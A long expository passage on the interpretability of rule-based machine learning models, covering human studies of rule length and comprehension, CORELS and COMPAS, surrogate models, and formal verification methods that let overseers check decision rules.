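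The second bound concerns the mental effort of applying the rules, which Ai and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person handles while working through a program. A nine-square board scores 10, and working out one legal move scores 34. An explanation has no benefit if applying it takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with minimal background knowledge. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) links the idea to the "human window", Michie's term for programs that balance storage and computation in a way that suits people.

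The researchers tested the window with noughts and crosses, disguised as a game about capturing islands and resources so that players would not recognise it. Players chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine and then faced 15 more. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only one group saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on a learned program. All the players knew the concept of a pair, which is two cells of a winning line with the third still empty.

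The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves the player with two pairs and the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair. With this rule, the player doesn't have to search through the opponent's replies. The rule for winning in three moves is much longer, taking seven clauses to write out in full. The player must make one pair, expect the opponent to block it, and then have a position that meets the two-move rule.

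The main comparison had 29 players in each group, all with middling scores before training. The explanations helped with positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028) but had no visible effect on those that could be won in one. In positions that took three moves to win, the players who saw explanations got worse (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues think these players learned only part of the rule and then misapplied it.

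The results fit the window but only weakly support it as a general law. The researchers estimated the first bound from the same trial, based on how much of the three-move rule players could describe afterwards. The limit was about two clauses for the general participants and four for students. A rule with seven clauses exceeds both, but the trial could hardly have contradicted a bound drawn from its own data. The evidence for the second bound is that the rules showed no benefit for one-move wins, but a small trial could have missed a benefit. A student sample, with two players in one group and seven in the other, was too small to be informative. Three earlier trials with undisguised noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The harm in three-move positions is still worth taking seriously, because the rules were correct and should have helped the players.

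### Longer rules that people prefer

A program learned two rules for recognising poisonous mushrooms from the same data. One has a single condition, a foul smell, and covers 2,160 mushrooms. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk, and covers 2,192. Neither makes a mistake on the data. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) think the longer kind of rule looks more convincing, even though the shorter kind is easier to apply.

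People often use "interpretable" to cover three different properties. One rule system is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it.

Fürnkranz and colleagues showed online workers 158 pairs of learned rules about mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and films. Each pair had a short rule and a long one of similar coverage, and the workers made 1,002 judgements of which was more plausible. The researchers measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when there is no relation and 1 when the two orderings agree completely. Workers tended to favour the longer rules for mushrooms (τ = 0.37) and cities (τ = 0.20), but τ was close to zero for traffic accidents and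 films.

Some of this preference came from misreading the word "and". In a rule, "and" narrows the cases down, but in "he invited friends and colleagues" it adds two groups together. When the researchers added test questions that screened for the logical meaning, the correlation for cities disappeared and the one for mushrooms fell to 0.28. More people failed the stricter test, so the remaining participants may also have been more careful. The participants' stated preferences would not have revealed that some of them misunderstood a word that occurs in almost every rule.

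In another experiment, participants compared pairs of rules about films and saw how many films each rule covered and how many it got right. One rule, for example, was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and another about 29 of 55 (53%). Across all the pairs, participants preferred rules with a higher success rate (τ = 0.24) but ignored how many films each rule covered. Overseers who judge this way will too readily accept rules based on only a few cases.

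Earlier studies reviewed by Fürnkranz and colleagues have conflicting findings on how length affects understanding. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models more understandable for data on labour, a subject they were expected to know, but smaller ones more understandable for data on contact lenses, which they were not expected to know about. Kononenko (1993) found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. By contrast, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people answered more slowly and less accurately with larger models, and Piltaver and colleagues (2016) also found larger trees harder to use.

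Much of the conflict between studies arises because they measured different things. Those that favour long rules mostly asked people for their opinion of a model, while those that favour short rules mostly tested whether people could use it. Familiarity also matters, because experts may expect a rule to mention every factor they consider themselves.

Recent work suggests that preferences also depend on the reader's profession. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of writing rules for loans and fraud detection. Finance and risk staff chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and point-based forms in 29%, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and point-based forms in 72%. These choices are weak evidence about comprehension, because with every form, 92–100% of responses correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Reported ease is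 also weak evidence, since a person can find a task easier without understanding it better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that explanations lowered the mental demand and effort that people reported, with little difference between formats.

### Applying a rule, stating it and finding its mistakes

People can predict a system's decisions well and still have a wrong idea of its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI system's decisions about time series, which are measurements taken over time, and then described its rule in their own words. Among those who received fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Only 12 of them stated the rule correctly, while 9 stated a wrong rule and 2 saw no pattern. Conversely, when the explanations were 85% correct, 17 people stated the rule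 correctly, but 9 of them predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. Some of the wrong descriptions may be clumsy wording, since unfamiliar data are hard to describe in a few sentences. Still, an overseer who predicts a system well on ordinary cases might be relying on a different rule, and would then be wrong about the unusual cases where the two rules give different answers.

Simplifying an explanation can create a similar gap. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught people to classify imaginary flowers, mushrooms and cacti. Participants saw two explained examples of each kind and then classified six new ones without help. Each of four groups received either full explanations, explanations with irrelevant details removed, explanations with similar details merged, or explanations with both changes. Merging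 details, such as replacing "water" and "mud" with "water or mud", made people significantly more accurate, while removing details made them significantly faster.

The merged descriptions are a kind of intermediate concept, and they helped, whereas the named concepts in Lage and colleagues' experiments slowed readers down. This may be because a description like "water or mud" includes its own definition, so readers don't have to look it up. That agrees with Lage and colleagues' finding that people read concepts faster when the rules spell them out.

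A detail that is irrelevant in some cases can matter in others. In one of the researchers' examples, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. All three flowers in the example have spiky leaves, so the simplified rule drops that condition. It gives the right answer for those three, but it would also predict a scent for a smooth-leaved flower that meets the other two conditions, which the original rule would not. A person who learned the simplified rule perfectly would be wrong about what the system does with that flower.

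Finding a mistake in the rules takes more than understanding them. Lage and colleagues recall a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals treated asthma patients more aggressively, but a doctor who relied on it could withhold care from people in danger. Anyone can apply a rule that lowers the risk score for asthma, but only a reader with some medical knowledge will object to it. The alien experiments deliberately excluded such knowledge. Their verification task tests whether people notice that a recommendation departs from the rules, not whether they notice that the rules are wrong. Fürnkranz and colleagues likewise told participants that they did not have to check whether the rules were correct. These experiments therefore barely test whether people can find mistakes in the rules, which is an overseer's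 most important task.

### From ten lines to thousands

Researchers often keep the material small for the participants' sake. *ReShap* (2026), for instance, describes a study in which 50 people work out the moves that a decision tree would make in Ms. Pac-Man. To limit the mental burden, it uses only one game, one tree and four trials per person. The largest decision set that Lage and colleagues tested had ten lines, the longest family program had eight rules, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues limited their data to six features. By contrast, Quinlan's rook and knight tree, which baffled a chess master, had 177 nodes.

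If each line still took 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, working through 5,000 rules for a single case would take about an hour and a half. But no experiment shows that the time per line stays constant. Readers could skip most of the lines if they had a search function. Without one, they might lose their place and have to start again. The estimates also come from people who passed a screening test that more than half the recruits failed, so the general public would probably do worse.

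Specialists might do better. Participants in Lage and colleagues' study spent about 19 minutes on average with rules about a fictional subject, whereas an auditor could have weeks to study the rules, colleagues to consult and a professional vocabulary. Shapiro's experience with the rook and pawn endgame suggests that such advantages matter, though he was learning the rules by building them. None of these trials gave specialists a large learned system and enough time to study it, so they don't show the most that a determined overseer could understand.

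These studies also can't show how well people answer questions about the system as a whole. Almost every task concerned one case or one rule at a time, and a person could answer it by finding the relevant lines. To find rules that conflict, even an overseer who follows every individual rule without error has to compare rules with each other, and a set of 5,000 rules contains about 12.5 million pairs.

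## Whether accurate rules have to be long

Overseers will get rules as short as those in the reading trials only if such rules can be accurate enough to use, and many researchers believe they usually can't. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. She points out that a chart of this trade-off from the US defence research agency DARPA has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

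Her claim mainly concerns tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a feature. The features must also be meaningful in themselves, such as age or income. On such data, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones.

### Three rules for predicting new charges

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses over 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared it with CORELS, their program for learning short rule lists. From the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced lists such as this one:

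1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Over ten splits of the data, CORELS's lists averaged 66.5% accuracy on people whose records it had not used, and COMPAS averaged 66.0%. Angelino and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between CORELS and learned models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The comparison with COMPAS alone is weak evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks its formula would be readable if the company published it. None of these models is very accurate, given that about 46% of the people faced a new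 charge and predicting "no" for everyone would be right 54% of the time.

The short list also makes fairness easier to discuss. Both COMPAS and CORELS wrongly predict new charges for Black people more often than for white people. Since the list uses only age, sex and prior offences, Angelino and colleagues could suggest a cause: the Black people in the data tended to be younger than the white people and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6. This doesn't make the list fair, but critics can see which features to dispute.

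### How CORELS proves that its list is optimal

ID3 and similar programs choose one test at a time and never reconsider it. If such a program produces a long or inaccurate model, nobody can tell whether a better short one exists. CORELS avoids this uncertainty by searching for the complete list with the lowest score:

R = (fraction of training cases that the list gets wrong) + λK

Here K is the number of rules, not counting the default, and λ is the penalty for each rule. In the COMPAS comparison λ was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth including only if it lowered the error rate by at least half a percentage point. With 6,217 training records, the rule had to fix at least 32 more errors than it introduced.

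CORELS had about 122 candidate conditions, which can form roughly 25 billion different sequences of five. It avoids scoring them all by using a method called branch and bound:

1. CORELS starts with an empty list, which gives everyone the default answer, and records its score as the best so far.
2. It extends the list by one rule in every possible way. Each result is the beginning of many longer lists.
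3. For each beginning, it adds the errors those rules have already made to their penalties. No longer list with the same beginning can score below this bound, because the first rule that applies settles a case and later rules can't correct it.
4. If the bound is no better than the best score so far, CORELS discards the beginning and every list that would have started with it. Otherwise it keeps the beginning for further extension, and updates the best score if the list has beaten it.
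5. When no beginnings remain, the best list found is optimal.

Suppose the best score so far is 0.350, and the first two rules of a list misclassify 34.5% of all the training records. The bound is 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, so CORELS can discard every longer list that starts with those two rules.

Further shortcuts make the search practical. For example, when people have identical features but different outcomes, any list must get some of them wrong, and CORELS includes those unavoidable errors in its bounds. On the Florida data, CORELS found the best list in about a second and needed about a minute to prove it was the best. Without the shortcut for people with identical features, it ran out of memory after more than two hours.

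The proof applies only to the training data, the candidate conditions and the chosen λ. It does not guarantee accuracy on new people, and a different set of features might allow a better list. Proofs also take much more time when longer lists are allowed. On records of police searches for weapons in New York, lowering λ from 0.04 to 0.0025 increased the optimal length from two rules to between six and ten, and the running time from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes.

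### Why a short model might exist

CORELS can show that a good short rule list exists for one dataset, but Rudin also has a general argument for expecting such models. The argument relies on the Rashomon set, which *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines as all the models that perform about equally well on a dataset. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the models under consideration that belong to this set. If 50 of 1,000 possible trees perform close enough to the best one, the ratio is 5%.

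The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001, when he observed that many different models often fit the same data equally well. He also thought that accurate prediction generally required complex models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the first observation undermines the second:

1. Many outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical features can have different outcomes.
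2. A complex model tends to fit this noise and then does worse on new cases, so analysts switch to a simpler class of models.
3. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models perform close to the best.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones. A large and varied set of good models is therefore likely to include a simple one.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that a large Rashomon set guarantees a simpler accurate model only under certain assumptions, including how well simple models can approximate the complex ones. Without those assumptions, the set could consist of thousands of equally unreadable models. The argument gives analysts a good reason to look for a short model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

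Rudin also accepts some length in an interpretable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that accuracy almost always trades off with sparsity, particularly in extremely small models, but finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In her 2025 paper, Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes additive models, which use a separate curve for each feature and add up the results. A page of curves is much easier to read than a random forest, though it may be harder to read than three rules.

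Readability can improve accuracy when the data are poor. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the nineteenth century. When the data were held constant, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But simple models let the power engineers find problems in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

### Images, language and newer tabular models

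Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate work on images and language. She says these problems have little noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, so the argument from noise doesn't apply to them. This explanation works less well for language. The first half of a sentence rarely determines the next word, yet large networks predict it far better than any short set of rules. Whether a short model is enough therefore can't depend only on noise.

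She has also tried to make image models more readable. A prototype network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head or throat, and adding up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A person can read the final sum, but a neural network still calculates how similar two heads are, and nobody can read that calculation in the same way.

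Rudin's argument has also become harder to defend for tabular data. She wrote in her 2025 paper that complex neural networks have made no progress on many noisy problems, and can't. Earlier that year, *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) described TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it predicted more accurately in a few seconds than the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. Those methods were mostly opaque too, so the result doesn't show how much less accurate a carefully optimised short rule list would be. But it does weaken the claim that complex networks can't improve predictions on tables. Whether a gain in accuracy justifies an unreadable model depends on the size of the gain, and a method can rank above others with only a very small one.

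### Length depends on vocabulary

The length of an accurate rule depends on the features as much as on the noise. Suppose there are ten yes-no features, and the task is to decide whether an even number of them are true. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so a decision tree that tests one feature at a time has to test all ten on every path. It therefore needs a leaf for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

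Accepting some errors hardly helps. A tree with 513 leaves can classify at most 75% of the combinations correctly, because at least half of the combinations end at leaves where its prediction is no better than a guess. ID3's information gain doesn't help either, because testing a feature gains no information until the other nine are known.

Nine rules can give the same answers if each one passes its result to the next. The first rule marks its result as "odd" if exactly one of features 1 and 2 is true. The second marks its result as "odd" if either the first result was odd or feature 3 is true, but not both. Seven more rules bring in the remaining features in the same way. If the last result is not odd, the answer is "even".

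Checking one case takes a person about the same effort with the tree's ten tests as with the chain's nine rules. The chain is easier to understand as a whole, because a reader can see that it is counting but would have to find the same pattern among the tree's 1,024 leaves. If the vocabulary included the number of true features, the single rule "answer yes if that number is even" would be enough.

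The running result is an intermediate concept, and it makes the rules much shorter because without it the tree would repeat the same work on every branch. But intermediate concepts don't always save space. Shapiro's hierarchy of chess concepts was slightly larger than the unstructured trees. A richer vocabulary can also hide complexity in the feature definitions.

This helps to explain why short rules do well on criminal records and badly on photographs. "Prior offences" already summarises years of a person's life, whereas the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing on its own. Much of Rudin's case therefore rests on her requirement that features be meaningful, because rules can be short when people have already invented such features.

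### Imitating an opaque model

An organisation that already uses an opaque model may prefer to explain it rather than replace it. One way is to fit a surrogate model, usually in four steps:

1. Collect cases, or generate artificial ones.
2. Run the opaque model on them and record its answers.
3. Train a readable model, such as a decision tree, to predict those answers instead of the true outcomes.
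4. Compare the two models on cases that the surrogate has not seen.

Craven and Shavlik (1996) applied this idea to neural networks in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree by querying a trained network. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples near the leaves, but TREPAN can generate more and use the network to classify them. It first extends the branches where the expected improvement in agreement with the network is largest.

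TREPAN's vocabulary also makes rules shorter, because it allows tests such as "at least five of these ten conditions hold". Expressing that test using only "and" would take 252 rules, one for each choice of five conditions.

Other methods find which combinations of inputs activate each unit inside the network, write these as rules, and combine the rules from one layer to the next. These rules follow the network's calculation more closely, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Local surrogates such as LIME avoid this problem by imitating the model only around one case.

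The standard measure of a surrogate's success is its fidelity, the fraction of cases on which it gives the same answer as the original model. Suppose a bank's model refuses 500 of 10,000 loan applications. A surrogate with the single rule "approve everyone" agrees with the model on the 9,500 approvals, so it has a high fidelity of 95%, but it explains none of the refusals, which are the decisions applicants are most likely to challenge.

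An overseer can run a surrogate and the model it explains on the same case, and ignore the surrogate whenever their outputs differ. Rudin therefore goes a little too far when she argues that if a tenth of a surrogate's explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the surrogate or the model behind it. Her other objection, that two models can give the same output for different reasons, is harder to answer.

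The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. It appears to treat age and history nonlinearly, and ProPublica's linear model could have used race to make up for the difference. An explanation can therefore match a model's outputs closely without identifying what produced them.

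### Extracted rules that are still too long

Surrogates can also be too long to read. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, trained a random forest of 50 trees on credit applications from homeowners and fitted a surrogate to it. The surrogate had 384 rules with 3,019 conditions in total, and 89% of the rules had more than five conditions.

They tried to make it readable by merging similar rules. A merged rule covers every case that the original rules covered, and the user decides how many exceptions it may have. Allowing more exceptions gives a shorter set that agrees less often with the 384 rules:

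| Rules | Conditions | Fidelity to the 384 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | 3,019 | 1.00 |
| 351 | 2,603 | 1.00 |
| 293 | 2,008 | 0.91 |
| 234 | 1,497 | 0.83 |
| 158 | 941 | 0.73 |

The shortest version still has over 900 conditions, and its predictions differ from those of the longer rules in more than a quarter of cases. It could match the forest even less often, because the 384 rules already only approximated the forest.

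Credit data don't necessarily need so many rules. According to Rudin, readable models performed as well as opaque ones in the public contest that the applications came from, and her team won a prize there with an additive model. Adilova and colleagues let their forest grow without a depth limit until it was perfectly accurate, presumably on its training data. Credit outcomes are noisy, so the forest had probably memorised noise, and the surrogate needed rules to reproduce it. A surrogate's length can therefore depend more on the model it imitates than on the problem.

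Merging worked better on a medical task. Adilova and colleagues reduced a tree for classifying fetal heart recordings from 109 rules to 54, with a fidelity of 0.90. In a 64-rule version, a single condition correctly described 881 of the 1,700 recordings. Many recordings were easy to classify, and the long rules covered the rest. The researchers did not test whether doctors found the shorter versions easier to understand.

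The number of rules is an imperfect measure of length in any case. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) proposes counting the conditions a reader has to consider for a typical case:

CREP = Σ (conditions for rule r) × (share of training cases that rule r decides)

In an ordered list, the conditions of all earlier rules also count. The three-rule list from Florida has five conditions, all of which count for anyone who gets the default answer.

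On ten datasets, RuleCOSI+ produced the fewest rules and the most accurate predictions overall, but it scored poorly on CREP because its rules formed an ordered list. Re-RX, which starts from a neural network, often produced more rules and was less accurate on average, but its CREP score was much better. The comparison therefore showed some trade-off between accuracy and readability, which rule counts alone would not have revealed.

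### Searching for short programs

Programs have the most flexible vocabulary, because they can define their own concepts and repeat a step. A loop of a few lines can decide whether an even number of features are true, however many features there are. A good program is hard to find among so many possibilities, so recent systems use language models to suggest sensible changes to candidate programs.

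FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023) present in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*, favours shorter programs among those with similar results when selecting which to develop further. To use its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve (Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a user supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score the results. Language models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the better ones become the basis for further changes. AlphaEvolve doesn't automatically favour simple code, but users can have a language model grade each program's simplicity and add that grade to the score.

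Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if much of its processing power is free, and that power goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for scoring how well a job fits a machine:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. A higher score means a better fit. A job that needs 20% of each scores −2.4, while one that needs 20% of the free processing power and 80% of the free memory scores −5.25. The sum of the two ratios is smallest, at 2, when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job needs equal shares of both resources.

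Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. They say Google chose it over a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, because it performed better and because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If so, Google did not give up any accuracy for readability, though this is the developers' own account of their system.

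An engineer can work out in a few minutes which options the formula ranks highest. But the code doesn't show why these four terms, equally weighted, should suit Google's jobs better than another combination. The evidence that they do comes from running the formula on simulations of past workloads and then on real machines.

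## Checking by machine the rules nobody has time to read

Google's engineers could read AlphaEvolve's formula in minutes, but they had to run it to learn whether it worked. When a rule system is too long to read, people have to check it mostly by other methods. In MIRI's 2013 post, Muehlhauser asked whether 100,000 rules would still be more transparent than a Bayesian network, which uses probabilities to record how quantities depend on one another. He pointed out that people can query such a network about a subject but may not be able to query the rules.

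His question involves three activities. Reading a system means going through its rules. Questioning it means having a program work out the answer to a question about one decision, such as why a bank refused a particular applicant. Proving something about it means showing that a statement is true in every possible case, such as that the bank never refuses anyone with a clean credit record.

A program may easily check a set of rules that is too long for anyone to read. At one second per line, roughly the rate in the alien experiments, a person would need 28 hours to go through 100,000 rules for a single case. Those rules form about five billion pairs, and a program that compares a million pairs a second can search them all for conflicts in under an hour and a half.

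### Finding a sufficient reason

As in the umbrella tree, a path through a decision tree can include tests that make no difference. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, show this with a tree of four yes-no features. Suppose the features describe loan applicants, and the bank approves anyone who has both a steady job and a clean credit record, or both a guarantor and a deposit. The tree asks:

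1. Does the applicant have a steady job? If not, go to question 3.
2. Is the credit record clean? If so, approve.
3. Is there a guarantor? If not, refuse.
4. Is there a deposit? If so, approve. If not, refuse.

Questions 3 and 4 appear twice in the tree itself because its branches never rejoin. An applicant with a job, a poor record, a guarantor and a deposit must go through all four questions before approval.

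To find a sufficient reason, a program looks at the paths that end in refusal. Each of them must conflict with at least one fact about the applicant, or the tree would have refused the loan:

| Path to a refusal | Facts that rule it out |
|---|---|
| no job, no guarantor | job, guarantor |
| no job, guarantor, no deposit | job, deposit |
| job, poor record, no guarantor | guarantor |
| job, poor record, guarantor, no deposit | deposit |

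A sufficient reason needs at least one fact from every row. The last two rows require the guarantor and the deposit, which also cover the first two rows. The applicant's job and credit record are therefore irrelevant to this decision, although the tree tested both.

With 20 features arranged in ten such pairs, a path can contain 20 tests although two facts are enough to decide the case. This can happen even in a tree where removing any node would reduce accuracy.

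Trees learned from real data also contain unnecessary tests. Izza and colleagues ran two tree-learning tools on public datasets, and on average 32% of the paths from one tool and 47% from the other contained at least one. Finding these tests took a fraction of a second per tree on average. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports them even in trees optimised to be small. In one deep tree for thyroid data, a path of length 40 had sufficient reasons of only five or six features, though some of that difference may be because the tree tests the same feature more than once.

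A shorter reason is easier to read, but it only shows which facts are enough for the decision. Suppose another applicant has all four advantages. The tree approves the loan after checking the job and the record, and those two facts are a sufficient reason. The guarantor and the deposit are also a sufficient reason, although they are not on the path. If the bank reports only the first reason, the applicant may wrongly conclude that losing the job would mean losing the loan. To learn what would change the decision, the applicant needs a contrastive reason, which is a set of features whose change can alter it. Here at least two features would have to change, such as the job and the guarantor.

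### How hard the questions are

A program can answer such questions quickly for a tree, but other models are more difficult. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared trees, linear models and neural networks by how the computing time grows with the size of the model. A linear model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply and compares the total with a threshold. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the comparison to forests, in which many trees vote. For yes-no features, the results are:

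| Question about one decision | Tree | Linear model | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle it? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features alter it? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
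| How many cases with these features get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In practice, the classes mean the following:

- **Polynomial:** the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Doubling a tree might make the work four or eight times as long, which is usually manageable.
- **NP-complete:** a program can quickly confirm a "yes" once it has the right set of features, but every known method of finding that set can take exponential time. Fifty features form about 10¹⁵ possible sets.
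- **coNP-complete:** one counterexample is enough for a "no", but a "yes" means ruling out every counterexample, which can again take exponential time.
- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** a program has to search for a set of features, and merely checking each candidate is a coNP problem. The question would probably remain hard even for a machine that solved NP problems instantly.
- **#P-complete:** the program has to count all the cases of some kind instead of finding one, which researchers believe is harder still.

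The third question is easy to answer for the linear model because its features don't interact. A program ranks the facts by how strongly each one supports the decision, then fixes them in that order until the remaining features can't reverse the decision, whatever their values. In a tree, the importance of one feature depends on the others, so no such ranking exists. A program can still find an irreducible sufficient reason for a tree in polynomial time, meaning one that is no longer sufficient if any fact is removed, but another reason using different features may be shorter.

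These results describe the worst case and assume unproven conjectures, such as that P and NP differ. Solvers often finish much sooner than the worst case suggests. Barceló and colleagues also say they are not offering a definitive account of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human judgement. A tree with a million leaves counts as easy by their measure, although no person could read it.

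Forests show most clearly how difficulty for a person differs from difficulty for a machine. Bassan and colleagues show that the questions remain hard in general even when every tree in the forest is tiny. When the number of trees is fixed, all the questions can be answered in polynomial time except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for a single tree. For the rest, their algorithms take time proportional to about mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations of leaves, while 50 such trees give 10¹⁰⁰. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where interpretability matters, although a person might find each deep tree harder to read. Linear models lose their advantage even sooner, since checking a sufficient reason is already hard when two of them vote.

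### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason must hold even for rare combinations of the other features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, review the complaint that such reasons can become too long to be informative. One remedy is to accept a set of features that keeps the decision the same with a high enough probability, such as 95%.

This weaker standard makes the computation harder. In the loan example, suppose each unknown feature is equally likely to be true or false. An applicant known only to have a guarantor then has a 62.5% chance of approval. Adding the poor credit record lowers it to 50%, because approval then depends entirely on the deposit. With a threshold of 60%, the guarantor alone is a good enough reason, but the guarantor and the poor record together are not. A program that removes one fact at a time can therefore stop too early,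 because removing two might work where removing one fails. Even for a single tree, finding an irreducible reason of this kind is NP-hard.

Bassan and colleagues also found that explaining a model's decisions across a fixed collection of records can be easier than explaining one decision. Even for a neural network, a program can find in polynomial time an irreducible set of features that keeps decisions the same with a high enough probability on average across those records. An auditor could use this set to learn which features a bank's model mostly depends on, but an average can hide a small group of applicants for whom the model uses other features. The records may also not resemble next year's applicants.

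This advantage disappears when the check must give certainty about all cases. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that it is hard, even for a linear model, to check whether one set of features determines every possible decision.

### How a solver proves a property

An overseer may care less about why the bank refused one person than about whether it could ever treat anyone in a certain way. Suppose the bank wants to be sure that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, and its rules form this ordered list:

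1. If the applicant earns under £30,000 and has a guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed £10,000, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

Each rule sounds reasonable. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can check them together:

1. It translates the list into a formula. The bank approves if the income is under £30,000 and there is a guarantor, or if the debts are at most £10,000.
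2. It makes two copies of the formula, for two applicants with the same debts and the same answer about a guarantor. The second applicant has the higher income.
3. It looks for values that make the first copy "approve" and the second "refuse".
4. The second applicant's refusal requires debts over £10,000. With such debts, the first applicant can be approved only by earning under £30,000 and having a guarantor.
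5. The second applicant then has a guarantor too, and must earn at least £30,000 to be refused. The solver might return incomes of £29,000 and £31,000, with debts of £12,000.

If the solver had shown that no such values exist, it would have proved the property for every possible applicant. Testing cannot prove this, because even a million tests might miss the combination that fails.

The same method works at a much larger scale. For a decision tree, a program can compare every path to an approval with every path to a refusal. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 250,000 comparisons. The overseer only has to read the property and any counterexample, not the tree.

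Neural networks are harder to check because they have no convenient list of paths. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues say in *FAME* (2026) that exact methods quickly become impractical for networks of realistic size. Explanations can be slow to compute even for specialised networks with simple signals. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), explaining decisions with one type of solver took hours, so the researchers also tried another.

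Boumazouza and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output instead of the exact output. If even the worst values within the bounds satisfy the property being checked, so does the network. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be too loose. The researchers use this method to find parts of an image that are enough to keep the network's answer the same, and report the first such explanations for a ResNet, a deep image network.

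They can't remove every pixel that is unnecessary on its own. If a bank approves anyone with a job or savings, an applicant with both would still get the loan after losing either one, but not after losing both. So their method bounds the combined effect of many pixels. The resulting guarantee covers only limited changes to the image, usually small ones, so it is weaker than the guarantee a sufficient reason gives in the loan tree.

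Boumazouza and colleagues note that a guarantee about a surrogate model need not hold for the original. If an organisation tried to avoid the difficulty by proving the property for the 384 rules extracted from the credit forest, for example, it still could not be certain that the forest itself had the property.

### Choosing and stating the property

The solver can find two applicants who show that the rules violate the bank's property, but the bank has to decide whether to change the rules or the property. The first rule may be a deliberate scheme for people on low incomes, in which case the rules are right and the property is too strict. Or the bank may decide that refusing someone for earning £2,000 more is absurd, in which case the rules need to change.

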